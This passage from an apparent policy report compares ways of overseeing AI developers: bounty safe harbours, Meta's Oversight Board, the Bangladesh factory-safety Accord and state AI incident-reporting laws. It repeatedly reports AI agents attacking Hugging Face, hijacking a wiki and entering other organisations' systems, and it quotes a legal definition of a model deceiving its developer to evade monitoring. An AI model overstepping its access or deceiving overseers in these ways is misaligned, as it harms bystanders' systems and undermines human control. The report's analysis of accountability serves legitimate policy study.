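She needs little protection for reading a public page. Reading it does not mean she has accepted any company's bounty offer, so she could ignore the bounties, warn the owner and publish immediately. She would give up only a reward that at least two of the three companies probably wouldn't pay. The rules would matter more if she then tested whether the company's products behaved the same way, because she would need an account and would have agreed to the company's terms.

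### The limits of a company's promise

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes some unauthorised computer access a crime and also allows civil lawsuits. A developer can authorise tests of its own systems and promise not to sue over them, but it can't do either on behalf of a stranger whose website the agents used. If the researcher logged into an account that the agents had created there, the developer's safe harbour would not stop the website's owner from suing her.

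As Longpre and colleagues point out, a company's safe harbour protects a researcher from civil claims but not from prosecution. But under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, last updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. They also don't bring charges merely because someone broke a public website's terms of service.

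The company's permission still helps a researcher with prosecutors, who will not charge her with access "without authorization" if a person entitled to authorise it had done so. But the company can withdraw its permission, and once she has received and understood a clear cease-and-desist letter, prosecutors treat any further access as unauthorised. A company that disliked her findings could therefore weaken her legal position by sending such a letter, although prosecutors would still have to consider whether her research was in good faith.

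The DOJ policy is only guidance, so a defendant can't enforce it in court. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. Soon after the policy's release, WSGR's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) noted that researchers might still face civil liability.

It also defines good-faith research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which fits some AI misconduct poorly. An agent that breaks into a server raises a security issue, but one that deceives people or fills a stranger's website with messages may not. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to protect good-faith testing of AI for trustworthiness. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* later quoted HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that the department's language "doesn't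 necessarily apply to all AI research".

Copyright law creates a smaller risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI trustworthiness research in its 2024 review. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office refused partly because it concluded that several common ways of testing AI models do not violate Section 1201. Researchers can cite this conclusion against some legal threats, but other techniques could still expose them to claims.

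In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills on advanced AI, four of which had already become law. None of the bills made researchers liable for anything, but all of them lacked a safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses an AI model.

### Proposals and what companies have adopted

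Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers' terms of service were deterring honest research. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Some researchers chose safer topics to avoid trouble, and others shared their findings only with close contacts.

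This evidence is mostly informal. It comes from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, and they withhold most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved. They also acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who decided against such research. The evidence therefore can't establish how common the problem is, and it may well miss the people the rules deterred most.

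Researchers asked AI companies to make two commitments. The first was a legal safe harbour covering every kind of flaw, including harmful outputs that the usage policy forbids. The company would no longer be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The second was a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. A company could provide this by offering an appeals process or by letting universities and non-profits vouch for researchers. The technical commitment is at least as important as the legal one, because a researcher who loses her account can't continue her work even if she is safe from a lawsuit.

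A company's automatic filters can obstruct an investigation even if nobody suspends an account. When Hugging Face began investigating the July attack, safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests, and a promise not to sue would not have prevented this. Hugging Face's staff turned to a model they could run on their own machines, according to disclose.io.

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues followed their first paper with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which focused more on what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed standard flaw reports and rules of engagement for researchers, and called on developers to run broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours. They also wanted shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone the flaw might affect, since competitors' models may have the same flaw and an ordinary bounty report goes only to the company that runs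 the bounty.

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, who thought the scope was still ambiguous. In 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which is the closest match to the proposals so far. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to waive some restrictions in its terms of service and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. It applies only to systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne names the 2025 paper among the recommendations behind the safe harbour, and advises companies not to decide by themselves whether research was in good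 faith.

Anthropic uses HackerOne but makes that decision itself, and in the platform's record of Anthropic's May policy, the AI safe harbour field is blank. Even if Anthropic adopted the safe harbour, the report about the website would probably remain out of scope, because HackerOne lets each company define what its programme covers.

Coordination between companies seems to have advanced less. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI was still arguing in September 2026 that the industry had no standard for disclosing incidents of unintended model behavior.

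### Rewards and open channels

Critics can fairly object that a bounty finds only what the company has decided to pay for. This is clearest in the private campaigns. In its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), OpenAI accepted applicants to test one model on ten questions about biological and chemical safety, with a top prize of $25,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a campaign that offered up to the same amount for jailbreaks that worked across many topics, and that started with researchers from the company's previous programme. These contests test safeguards the company already worries about well, but they are unlikely to uncover a danger it has not thought of.

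Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Outsiders evidently find flaws when a company pays for reports, but the total doesn't show whether anyone reported a model acting on its own, or how many reports Google turned away.

In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical security flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). This gives skilled researchers even more reason to spend their time looking for conventional security holes.

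The companies have a reasonable case for keeping the paid categories narrow. A programmer can often fix a software bug in a day, whereas changing how a model behaves may take months of research and retraining. If a company paid for every strange output, it would also receive many weak reports. Anthropic already reserves the right to close theoretical or AI-written submissions that lack a working demonstration.

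These are arguments against paying for every report, but a company could still promise to read and answer those it does not pay for. It could accept accounts of any harmful behaviour by its systems, including behaviour that the reporter can't reproduce, and acknowledge each within a few days. It could also tell the reporter whether the agents were its own and let her warn anyone they were harming. Anthropic's safety address could serve this purpose if the company extended its existing promises to reports sent there. This would mostly take staff time, and AI models could do much of the initial sorting.

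OpenAI has taken a similar step for its own staff. It was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues when it disclosed six more incidents in September 2026, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Employees can see far more than outsiders, so this may catch more problems than a public channel would. But the company still decides what to do about them, and the process is no use to an outsider whose website the agents have taken over.

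A company would still control any channel it ran, and could ignore an embarrassing report or take months to reply. Since January 2026, California law has required the state's emergency services office to run a channel through which "a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident, as disclose.io notes. The researcher could use it without the company's permission, though what she had seen would have to meet the law's definition of such an incident.

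## Meta's Oversight Board and manipulated media

A bug bounty lets outsiders report a problem, but the company alone decides what to do about it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given up some of that control over the posts on its platforms. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings Meta has promised to follow. The board had 20 members from around the world in July (Oversight Board, 2026). Its powers come from documents that Meta agreed to, so it is a contractual overseer. It has issued recommendations since 2020, so it has a longer record than any of the AI testing agreements described so far.

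### How Meta tied itself to the Board

In October 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, signed a Trust Agreement with a group of trustees. Meta funds the trust, which owns a company that employs the Oversight Board's staff and signs contracts with Board members, so the members have no employment contract with Meta. A charter sets out the Board's authority, and the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) supply the detail. If the documents conflict, the Trust Agreement takes precedence, followed by the charter and then the bylaws.

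Meta selects three to six individual trustees and one corporate trustee. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) tasked the trust with overseeing payroll, accounts and the annual budget. The individual trustees formally appoint new Board members, whom the Board chooses by vote. They can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never because of a decision about content.

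Under the bylaws, Meta funds the trust for at least six years in advance and cannot take the money back. It decides on later funding after reading the trust's reports.

### Binding decisions and advice

The Board can decide whether an individual post stays up, stays up behind a warning screen or comes down. Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way, if it determines that it has the technical capacity.

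The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must answer publicly within 60 days, but it can say no.

Some of these terms are much better than those METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI. Meta can check a decision for personal information before publication, but it has no right to change the substance. Meta must also give the Board basic facts about each post, but it can refuse further requests if it decides that the Board does not reasonably need the information or that it should be withheld for legal, privacy or safety reasons.

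It is less clear what anyone could do if Meta disobeyed a binding decision. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the Board's decisions "technically bind no one." The trustees have a contract with Meta, but the user who won the appeal did not sign it, and a court would struggle to calculate damages for a missing Facebook post. Meta's main reason to comply is probably that people would see it break a public promise.

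Unlike METR's agreements, the Board does give ordinary people a way to start a case. Anyone with an active account who has reported a post and exhausted Meta's own appeals can apply, but the chance of a hearing is tiny. According to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, the Board published a little over 200 decisions in roughly its first five years, out of millions of requests.

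### The altered video of President Biden

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden. The original footage, from October 2022, showed him placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had asked him to put it. Someone had looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the post. Meta's systems closed the report without review, and on appeal a human reviewer left the post up. The user who had reported it then appealed to the Oversight Board.

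Meta's rule on manipulated media allowed it to remove a video only if someone had used AI to make or alter it, the alteration would probably mislead an average person, and the video showed someone saying words they had not said. In the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the majority found that the clip met none of these conditions because its maker had not used AI, the looping was obvious, and it showed Biden doing something rather than saying something.

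Meta told the Board that when it wrote the rule, it thought videos with fake speech were the most misleading and the easiest to detect reliably. That may have been sensible then, but the rule covered only one technique and one kind of deception, so it did not apply to a crude edit that made the same sort of false accusation.

On 5 February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up, "based on the Community Standards as they now exist." The gap in the rule was one reason. The Board also tests Meta's decisions against international human rights standards, and the majority thought removing misleading media was usually excessive when a label would be enough. Some members disagreed and would have removed the clip even under the existing rules, because they considered it false evidence of a serious crime.

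A removal order would have done little about the gap anyway. It would have applied to a post with fewer than 30 views, and to identical posts in a similar context. Meta's reviewers would still have had the old rule in front of them when the next altered video arrived. The Board could change the rule only by persuading Meta to change it, so it made three recommendations:

1. Extend the rule to audio, to people doing things they had not done, and to every method of making or altering the material.
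2. State which harms the rule is meant to prevent, such as interference with voting.
3. Stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and label it instead.

The first recommendation widened the rule and the third made it milder. The Board left photographs out for the time being because it worried that Meta would catch only some altered ones, which might lead people to trust any photograph without a label. It also worried that users would stop noticing labels if they saw too many.

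In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed Meta's announcement that it would fully implement all three recommendations. The Board deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to know how much, because Meta had told it before the decision that it already planned to update the rule following a policy review in 2023. The Board's advice may have changed the content of the update or hurried it along.

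The process was also slow, with the decision coming nine months after the post, and Meta was free to keep the old rule throughout. If Meta had rejected the recommendations, the Board could only have criticised it and waited for another case.

### Deepfakes in 2026

The Board returned to AI-generated media several times in 2026. Early in the year it urged Meta to invest in better detection tools and work more closely with other platforms. Engadget reported in April that Meta had not yet formally responded. *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* (Moon, 2026) describes the Board's suggestions in June for making it easier for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes.

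On 17 September the Board decided two cases together. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that both concerned deepfakes, one of a councillor in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner. The Board told Meta to take both down and made nine recommendations.

The councillor's case shows how the Board can act on AI-generated material when another rule happens to cover it. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a realistic video in which the councillor appeared to excuse sexual violence by refugees. She and another person both reported it and appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed the post until the Board raised it. Meta then concluded that the video broke no rules and did not merit an AI label.

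In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, a majority of the Oversight Board ordered the video's removal under the rule against hateful conduct because the video accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. Meta had read the words as referring only to some refugees. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views and was not hate speech.

A majority of the Board found that, without the hate speech, the video should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label, even though it was deceptive. So if the fake councillor had instead announced that she wanted to close a popular school, the Board would probably have left the video on Facebook. The bylaws do not list AI labels among the outcomes that Meta must implement, so it is unclear whether the Board could have forced Meta to add one.

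For deepfakes in general, the Board could again only advise Meta. It called for wider use of the "High Risk" label, measures to slow the spread of deceptive AI content, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it, and more data on when Meta applies labels. It described the existing rules as "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

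This makes the success of 2024 look less complete. Meta had agreed to label altered media, but in the councillor's case one group of Board members observed that Meta does not apply many AI labels in practice. A company can adopt a recommendation in full and still enforce it badly. The bylaws gave Meta until 16 November to respond to the September recommendations, and it is still unclear whether Meta will carry them out.

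### Chatbots and other AI companies

In all these cases, a person chose to post altered or invented material. The Board has much less authority when an AI system misbehaves by itself. Its bylaws limit review to content that users create on Facebook or Instagram, and they exclude private messages and anything on WhatsApp or Messenger. If Meta's own chatbot gave someone dangerous advice in a private conversation, that advice would seem to be outside the Board's scope. If the user posted a screenshot of it on Facebook, the Board could decide whether the screenshot stayed up, but it could not order Meta to change the chatbot.

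Meta can choose whether to make content from new features available to the Board. The Board can review content from other services only if Meta agrees.

The Board has wanted to work with AI companies for some time, and it began talks with Meta about doing so in autumn 2025. A source told Engadget that some AI companies had privately shown interest. The plan requires Meta to approve changes to the Board's legal documents. Meta had not approved them as of April 2026, and Quartz (2026) still described the matter as unresolved in May. Meta readily approved changes when the trust funded a new body to settle content disputes in Europe, but it has a commercial reason for caution here because AI companies are its competitors. It also has a legitimate reason, since Board members have received years of confidential briefings on how Meta works.

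In the meantime the Board has published its opinions, the only power it can use without permission. In July it released a study of models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026) reports the main result, that the models refused to produce political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. The study was research, so none of the companies had to respond to it.

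In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience as a Board member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. On 1 October the Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to a summary in Sina Finance (2026), the Board argued that an overseer must have a diverse membership and be independent of the companies it oversees. The Board's members have relevant experience, but they also have an interest in finding new work for the Board.

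### Who counts Meta's compliance

The figure usually cited for Meta's compliance is 75%. Engadget attributes it to the Board and defines it as the share of recommendations that led Meta to agree to at least some changes. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives about the same percentage for more than 300 recommendations made between 2020 and 2025, but describes it as the share that were "implemented". A recommendation that Meta partly accepted but never acted on should count only under Engadget's definition.

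The Board does set tests for individual recommendations. In the Biden case, it would treat the labelling recommendation as implemented only once Meta had launched the labels and reported how often it used them in the first 90 days. Such tests make the Board's judgements easier to check, but the Board is still counting the results of its own work, and both it and Meta look better when the implementation rate is high. The rate also counts a minor clarification the same as a change that affects billions of posts.

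### Control of money and scope

In 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its hate speech rules without consulting the Board. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 members, urged the Board to resign. Its letter, quoted in Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, accused Meta of having "abandoned any pretense of oversight". The episode exposed the greatest weakness in the Board's authority, which is that Meta can rewrite most of the rules the Board applies. Meta can therefore get its way without disobeying a ruling or amending the bylaws.

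The members did not resign. In April 2025 the Board publicly criticised the changes and asked Meta to assess whether they could cause uneven harm around the world, especially in countries in crisis. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, said Meta still appeared committed to the Board, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

Meta also has influence over the Board through its funding. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta had also been referring fewer cases to the Board. The next month, Meta promised more money, which MediaPost put at $13 million, to keep the Board running through 2028. That is small compared with the more than $280 million the Board had already received.

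Carozza defended the Board in *META REAFFIRMS COMMITMENT TO OVERSIGHT BOARD WITH ADDITIONAL FUNDING*, pointing out that the new money would also go into the irrevocable trust and that other companies had not yet accepted this level of public scrutiny. The trust is a safeguard because Meta cannot reclaim its payments after an embarrassing decision. Meta also acknowledges that it cannot fire members. The Board's harsh decisions of September 2026, four months after the new funding, are some evidence that the protection works.

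The bylaws also protect some of the Board's existing powers. Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to remove any authority given to the Board in the article on Meta's commitments. The article on what users can appeal has weaker protection. Meta can amend it after consulting the Board if the trustees who manage the Board's company consent, and they may not unreasonably refuse.

None of these safeguards obliges Meta to extend the Board's scope or to pay for it after 2028. Meta keeps residual control over both, so it could let the Board close without breaking any promise. Platformer reported that the work could continue if the trust broke with Meta and created a new entity to serve other technology companies. That entity would need new agreements with each of them.

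## The Bangladesh Accord: a safety contract with binding arbitration

In 2013, clothing brands and trade unions wrote an agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh that outsiders can enforce through binding arbitration. More than a decade of use has tested it, including on a hazard it did not cover. Nobody has yet written such an agreement for AI oversight.

The brands and unions acted after Rana Plaza, a building that housed garment factories, collapsed in April 2013, killing at least 1,138 people. Two brands had already signed a draft agreement by 2012, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe*, but it needed four signatures to take effect, and the other brands held back until the disaster.

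According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh began with 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 it had 220 brands. Four labour-rights groups signed as witnesses. The steering committee had three members from the brands, three from the unions, and a chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.

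### From inspection to arbitration

Brands had to tell the Accord which factories they used. Independent engineers inspected these factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and the Accord published their reports. It also published a list of suppliers, but did not disclose which brand bought from which factory.

Each factory then received a corrective action plan with deadlines for repairs. Article 12 required the brands to make their suppliers meet the deadlines, and Article 22 required the brands to negotiate commercial terms that made the repairs affordable. A factory that closed for repairs had to keep its workers employed and paid for up to six months.

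The factory owners had not signed the Accord, so under the rule of privity the unions could not enforce it against them. Instead, the Accord pressured the owners through their customers. When an owner refused to make repairs, the factory's buyers sent a notice and then a warning letter. If the owner still refused, every signatory brand had to stop buying from the factory. Until 2019, the brands also had to stop buying from the owner's other factories.

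The unions could take action against a brand that broke its own promises. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) reproduces the clause. A dispute went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process." A court in the brand's home country could enforce the award, relying where applicable on the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitral awards.

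By July 2017, engineers had inspected 1,800 factories and found over 118,000 hazards, according to IndustriALL's *Statement on the fatal explosion at Multifabs Limited garment factory in Bangladesh*. Factories had fixed 79% of the hazards from the first round of inspections. The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council now runs the inspections, and its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) has the latest figures. On 30 June 2026, the council covered 1,773 factories and had recorded 156,325 fire, electrical and structural findings, over 60,000 of them from follow-up visits. It had verified repairs for 81% of all findings. The two percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the council changed its method in January 2026.

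### The unions' two cases

IndustriALL and UNI filed two arbitrations against two global fashion brands in 2016, one on 8 July and the other on 11 October. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, administered both. According to its *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the unions alleged that each brand had failed to make its suppliers meet repair deadlines and had failed to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. They asked the tribunal to declare a breach, order each brand to put repair costs in escrow, and award workers extra pay for working in hazardous conditions.

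These requests avoided the problem that ordinary damages are worth little to an overseer. The unions sought money for repairs and for the workers, so they did not have to show a financial loss of their own.

The steering committee had investigated both complaints and failed to reach a majority on either. In the second case, the three brand members found the complaint had no merit, and the three union members disagreed. The brands then argued that the unions could not go to arbitration because the committee had to decide the dispute first, and a deadlock was not a decision. If the tribunal had agreed, the brand members could have blocked any case by voting together.

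The tribunal rejected this argument on 4 September 2017. It found that the Accord did not prescribe what a decision had to contain, and that the committee had investigated thoroughly and recorded its conclusion in writing.

The brands also argued that flaws in the arbitration clause might make it unworkable, but they agreed to arbitrate under a standard set of United Nations rules "for the purposes of the current dispute only". The unions therefore benefited from some cooperation by the brands they were suing. An AI contract adapted from the Accord should itself set the procedural rules, the legal seat and the method of appointing arbitrators, because a company has less reason to agree to them once a dispute has begun.

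Both brands settled and paid more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs, according to IndustriALL (2018). The cases closed in July 2018, two years after the first filing. UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, said they proved the Accord's power to hold companies accountable. The cases show that the unions could bring a reluctant brand before a tribunal and obtain money for repairs. But the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the agreement, so it remained unclear how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable.

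The public also never learned which brands they were. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017), the tribunal weighed the public interest against the Accord's own protection of the brands' reputations. The tribunal allowed redacted documents to be published but kept the brands' names secret. This removed much of the reputational pressure that contractual overseers usually rely on, although the unions needed that pressure less because they could enforce an award.

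### The boiler explosion at Multifabs

The Accord's opening text, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, commits the parties to a broad goal, an industry whose workers need not fear fires, collapsing buildings or any other accident that sensible precautions could prevent. A boiler explosion is such an accident. But the inspections covered only the boiler room, which had to have fire-resistant walls, and did not check whether the boiler itself might explode.

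On 3 July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, killing 13 people and bringing down part of the building. Lindex, one of the factory's buyers, wrote in *Updated information about the tragic accident at Multifabs Ltd* that recent inspections by the Accord and another programme had found no problems with the boiler's location and surroundings. Both inspections may have been accurate, but neither addressed the risk of the boiler exploding.

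The government was responsible for inspecting boilers, but the Dhaka Tribune reported that only six government inspectors covered 5,000 boilers. It also reported local investigators' first finding, that the Multifabs boiler had passed its expiry date nine days before the blast. They had not yet established whether this caused the explosion. An injured worker recalled a warning light and strange noises shortly beforehand, and said that the boiler operator and others in charge had told workers it was nothing.

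The scope clause did not cover this hazard, but the labour-rights groups that had signed the Accord as witnesses had foreseen it. They had been asking for the Accord to cover boilers since 2014, as they pointed out the day after the explosion in the Worker Rights Consortium's *Bangladesh Factory Explosion Shows Need to Expand Accord Inspections to Boilers* (2017). They also wanted it to cover generators, gas lines and freight lifts.

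Arbitration probably could not have closed the gap. The unions could sue a brand for failing to secure a repair that the inspectors had ordered, but the inspectors had no mandate to order repairs to boilers. Only the steering committee could change the safety standard, so it held residual control. The unions had half the votes on the committee, which gave them far more influence over scope than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, but they still needed support from the brands to change the standard.

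The renewed agreement, announced days before the explosion, allowed wider inspections. The Accord began a trial of boiler inspections in September 2018. Just Style reported that inspectors examined 35 boilers at 17 factories and found defects in all of them. At four factories, they found dangers serious enough to require an immediate shutdown. The factories complied and repaired those boilers within days.

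In June 2019 the steering committee decided to add boilers to the regular inspections from that September. Factories refused to cooperate and brands did little about it, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025). Rubana Huq, then president of the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), which represents factory owners, argued that the industry should handle boiler safety itself. The full boiler programme began only in December 2020, after the council took over and more than three years after the Multifabs explosion.

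Boiler inspections then progressed slowly. *Backsliding Toward Disaster?*, a memo written with two of the other witness groups, found that 1,211 of 1,476 covered factories still had no complete boiler inspection in December 2024. *Steam Boilers in Ready-Made Garments Industry in Bangladesh* (Siraj, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) reports far more factories inspected, 1,386 by March 2023, but it counts visual checks. A complete inspection also includes looking inside the boiler and testing it under pressure. In January 2025 a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels, another covered factory, and injured at least 30 people. The memo found no record that the council had inspected it.

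Inspections sped up after the council decided to hire 27 more engineers. By June 2026 it had inspected 3,128 of 4,007 boilers, at 1,302 of the 1,387 factories that had them. It had verified repairs for only 13% of the 23,871 boiler findings, though regular follow-up inspections had begun just a year earlier. But inspectors found critical defects in 641 boilers, and factories had fixed or shut down all of them, some only temporarily.

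The Accord eventually adapted to a hazard outside its original scope, but the decision came five years after the first request, and inspectors took another seven years to reach most of the boilers. Boilers remain a danger. *12 sustain burns in boiler explosion at Gazipur garment factory* (2026) reports that an explosion burned about a dozen people at the Ali Fashion factory in Gazipur on 3 December 2026. It is unclear whether the council's programme covered that factory.

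### The dispute with the government and the 2020 handover

The Bangladeshi government and factory owners had considerable power over the Accord's inspectors. Owners who had lost their customers went to court, and one 2018 case became a means of forcing the Accord out. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Government’s Safety Inspection Agencies Not Ready to Take Over Accord’s Work* (2019) accused the government of using Supreme Court proceedings to stop the programme from operating. The contract between the brands and the unions remained valid, but it was of limited use if inspectors could not enter the factories.

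In May 2019 the steering committee agreed with the BGMEA to hand over its work in Bangladesh. The RMG Sustainability Council took over on 1 June 2020, with a staff of 200, according to The Daily Star. Factory owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the seats on its board. The unions' share of the votes therefore fell from half to a third, and the owners gained a vote on the inspections of their own factories.

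The witness groups argue that this weakened enforcement. When the council expels a factory, signatory brands must stop buying from it. The council expelled 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and only five in the first ten months of 2024. Safer factories could explain part of the decline. But the council had also introduced an extra grace period for factories that seemed willing to cooperate, and the minutes of a 2023 board meeting record that it had become "much easier" for factories to escape sanctions.

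The groups have stronger evidence about what happened after factories were expelled. In the 2019 deal, the steering committee gave up the rule that brands must immediately drop every factory that shared an owner with an expelled one. In return, the owners' associations promised to withdraw an expelled factory's export paperwork within four weeks. If they missed the deadline, the old rule would apply again. Where complete data existed, the associations took more than 13 months on average. Of the 57 factories that the council expelled up to October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and 13 were still supplying signatory brands. The council never applied the old rule, even though the contract clearly set out when it should. The council included representatives of the factory owners, whom the rule would have penalised.

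The witness groups are not neutral, since they campaign for workers and want the unions to regain half the votes, but they drew on customs records and the council's own documents. The Centre for Policy Dialogue, a Bangladeshi think tank, also criticised the council for late data and irregular updates about its board meetings in *Emerging Concerns of Occupational Safety and Health of the RMG Industry* (2023). It found problems with the state inspectors too, including fewer inspections and underreported accidents, which suggests that simply transferring the work to the government would not have solved the problem.

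### Evidence of its effects

The Clean Clothes Campaign credits the Accord with a drastic fall in deaths and injuries. This is plausible, since factories removed locks from exits, installed fire doors and strengthened weak buildings, but we can't tell from the number of repairs how many lives they saved. The campaign also finds that incidents have risen since 2021, mostly in factories the programme doesn't cover. This is consistent with the inspections working, but covered factories supply international brands and may differ from the others in many ways. The campaign's recent figures also come from news reports, which miss many accidents.

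The effects on factory owners are harder to assess. The brands had promised to make repairs affordable, and the 2016 cases suggest that the unions doubted every brand had done so. Cost still causes conflict. In October 2025 the council's board agreed to let workers use its complaints system for problems other than safety. The owners' associations supported the change at the meeting but soon withdrew their support when members worried about the expense and extra work.

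The programme's scope also remains a problem. In February 2024, a gas pipeline explosion injured 14 workers at a textile plant across the street from a covered garment factory in the same company group. The programme did not cover the plant because it made textiles rather than finished clothes and stood on a separate site.

The brands and unions renewed the agreement in 2018, 2021 and 2023, and extended the programme to Pakistan. The International Accord, as it is now called, announced in September 2026 that it had a record 300 brands, which buy from over 2,000 factories with more than 3.4 million workers. It says the 2023 agreement runs for three years and then renews automatically for another three. But IndustriALL wrote in April that the current agreement would end in 2026 and that the parties would renegotiate it. The record of renewals is encouraging, but brands can bargain for weaker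 terms each time.

### Differences from AI agreements

The Accord gave its inspectors regular access before anything went wrong, whereas METR and Redwood had to negotiate access to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The Accord also relied on customers, who could take their business elsewhere. Large companies that buy AI services could likewise promise to drop a developer that refused an inspection. However, there are thousands of garment factories and only a few developers of the most capable models, so switching would probably be harder for an AI customer than for a clothing brand.

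Engineers can also check a fire door or a boiler against an established standard. AI evaluators have much less guidance for judging whether a model is likely to attack a stranger's computer, so an arbitrator would find it harder to decide whether a developer had fixed the problem.

The most important difference is that unions signed the Accord. They represented workers who could die in an unsafe factory, and as parties to the contract they could take a brand to arbitration. Hugging Face had no such right under OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood, and Anthropic's agreement with METR gave none to the organisations whose systems Claude entered. It would be hard to give everyone at risk from AI agents a similar right because most of them don't know in advance that they are at risk and have no union to represent them. But companies that host software or AI models are obvious targets, and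 a group of them could ask developers for an agreement that the group could enforce.

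## Incident-reporting laws in three American states and the European Union

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required AI companies to report certain incidents to the state. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The Bangladesh Accord had a similar gap, since its inspectors could not order repairs to a boiler until the steering committee widened their mandate.

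New York and Illinois have passed laws that define a reportable incident the same way. The European Union's reporting duty has different wording and different gaps, but the European Commission can investigate a company even if it has reported nothing.

### Four kinds of incident

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It applies to any *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident". In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the term covers four kinds of event:

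1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

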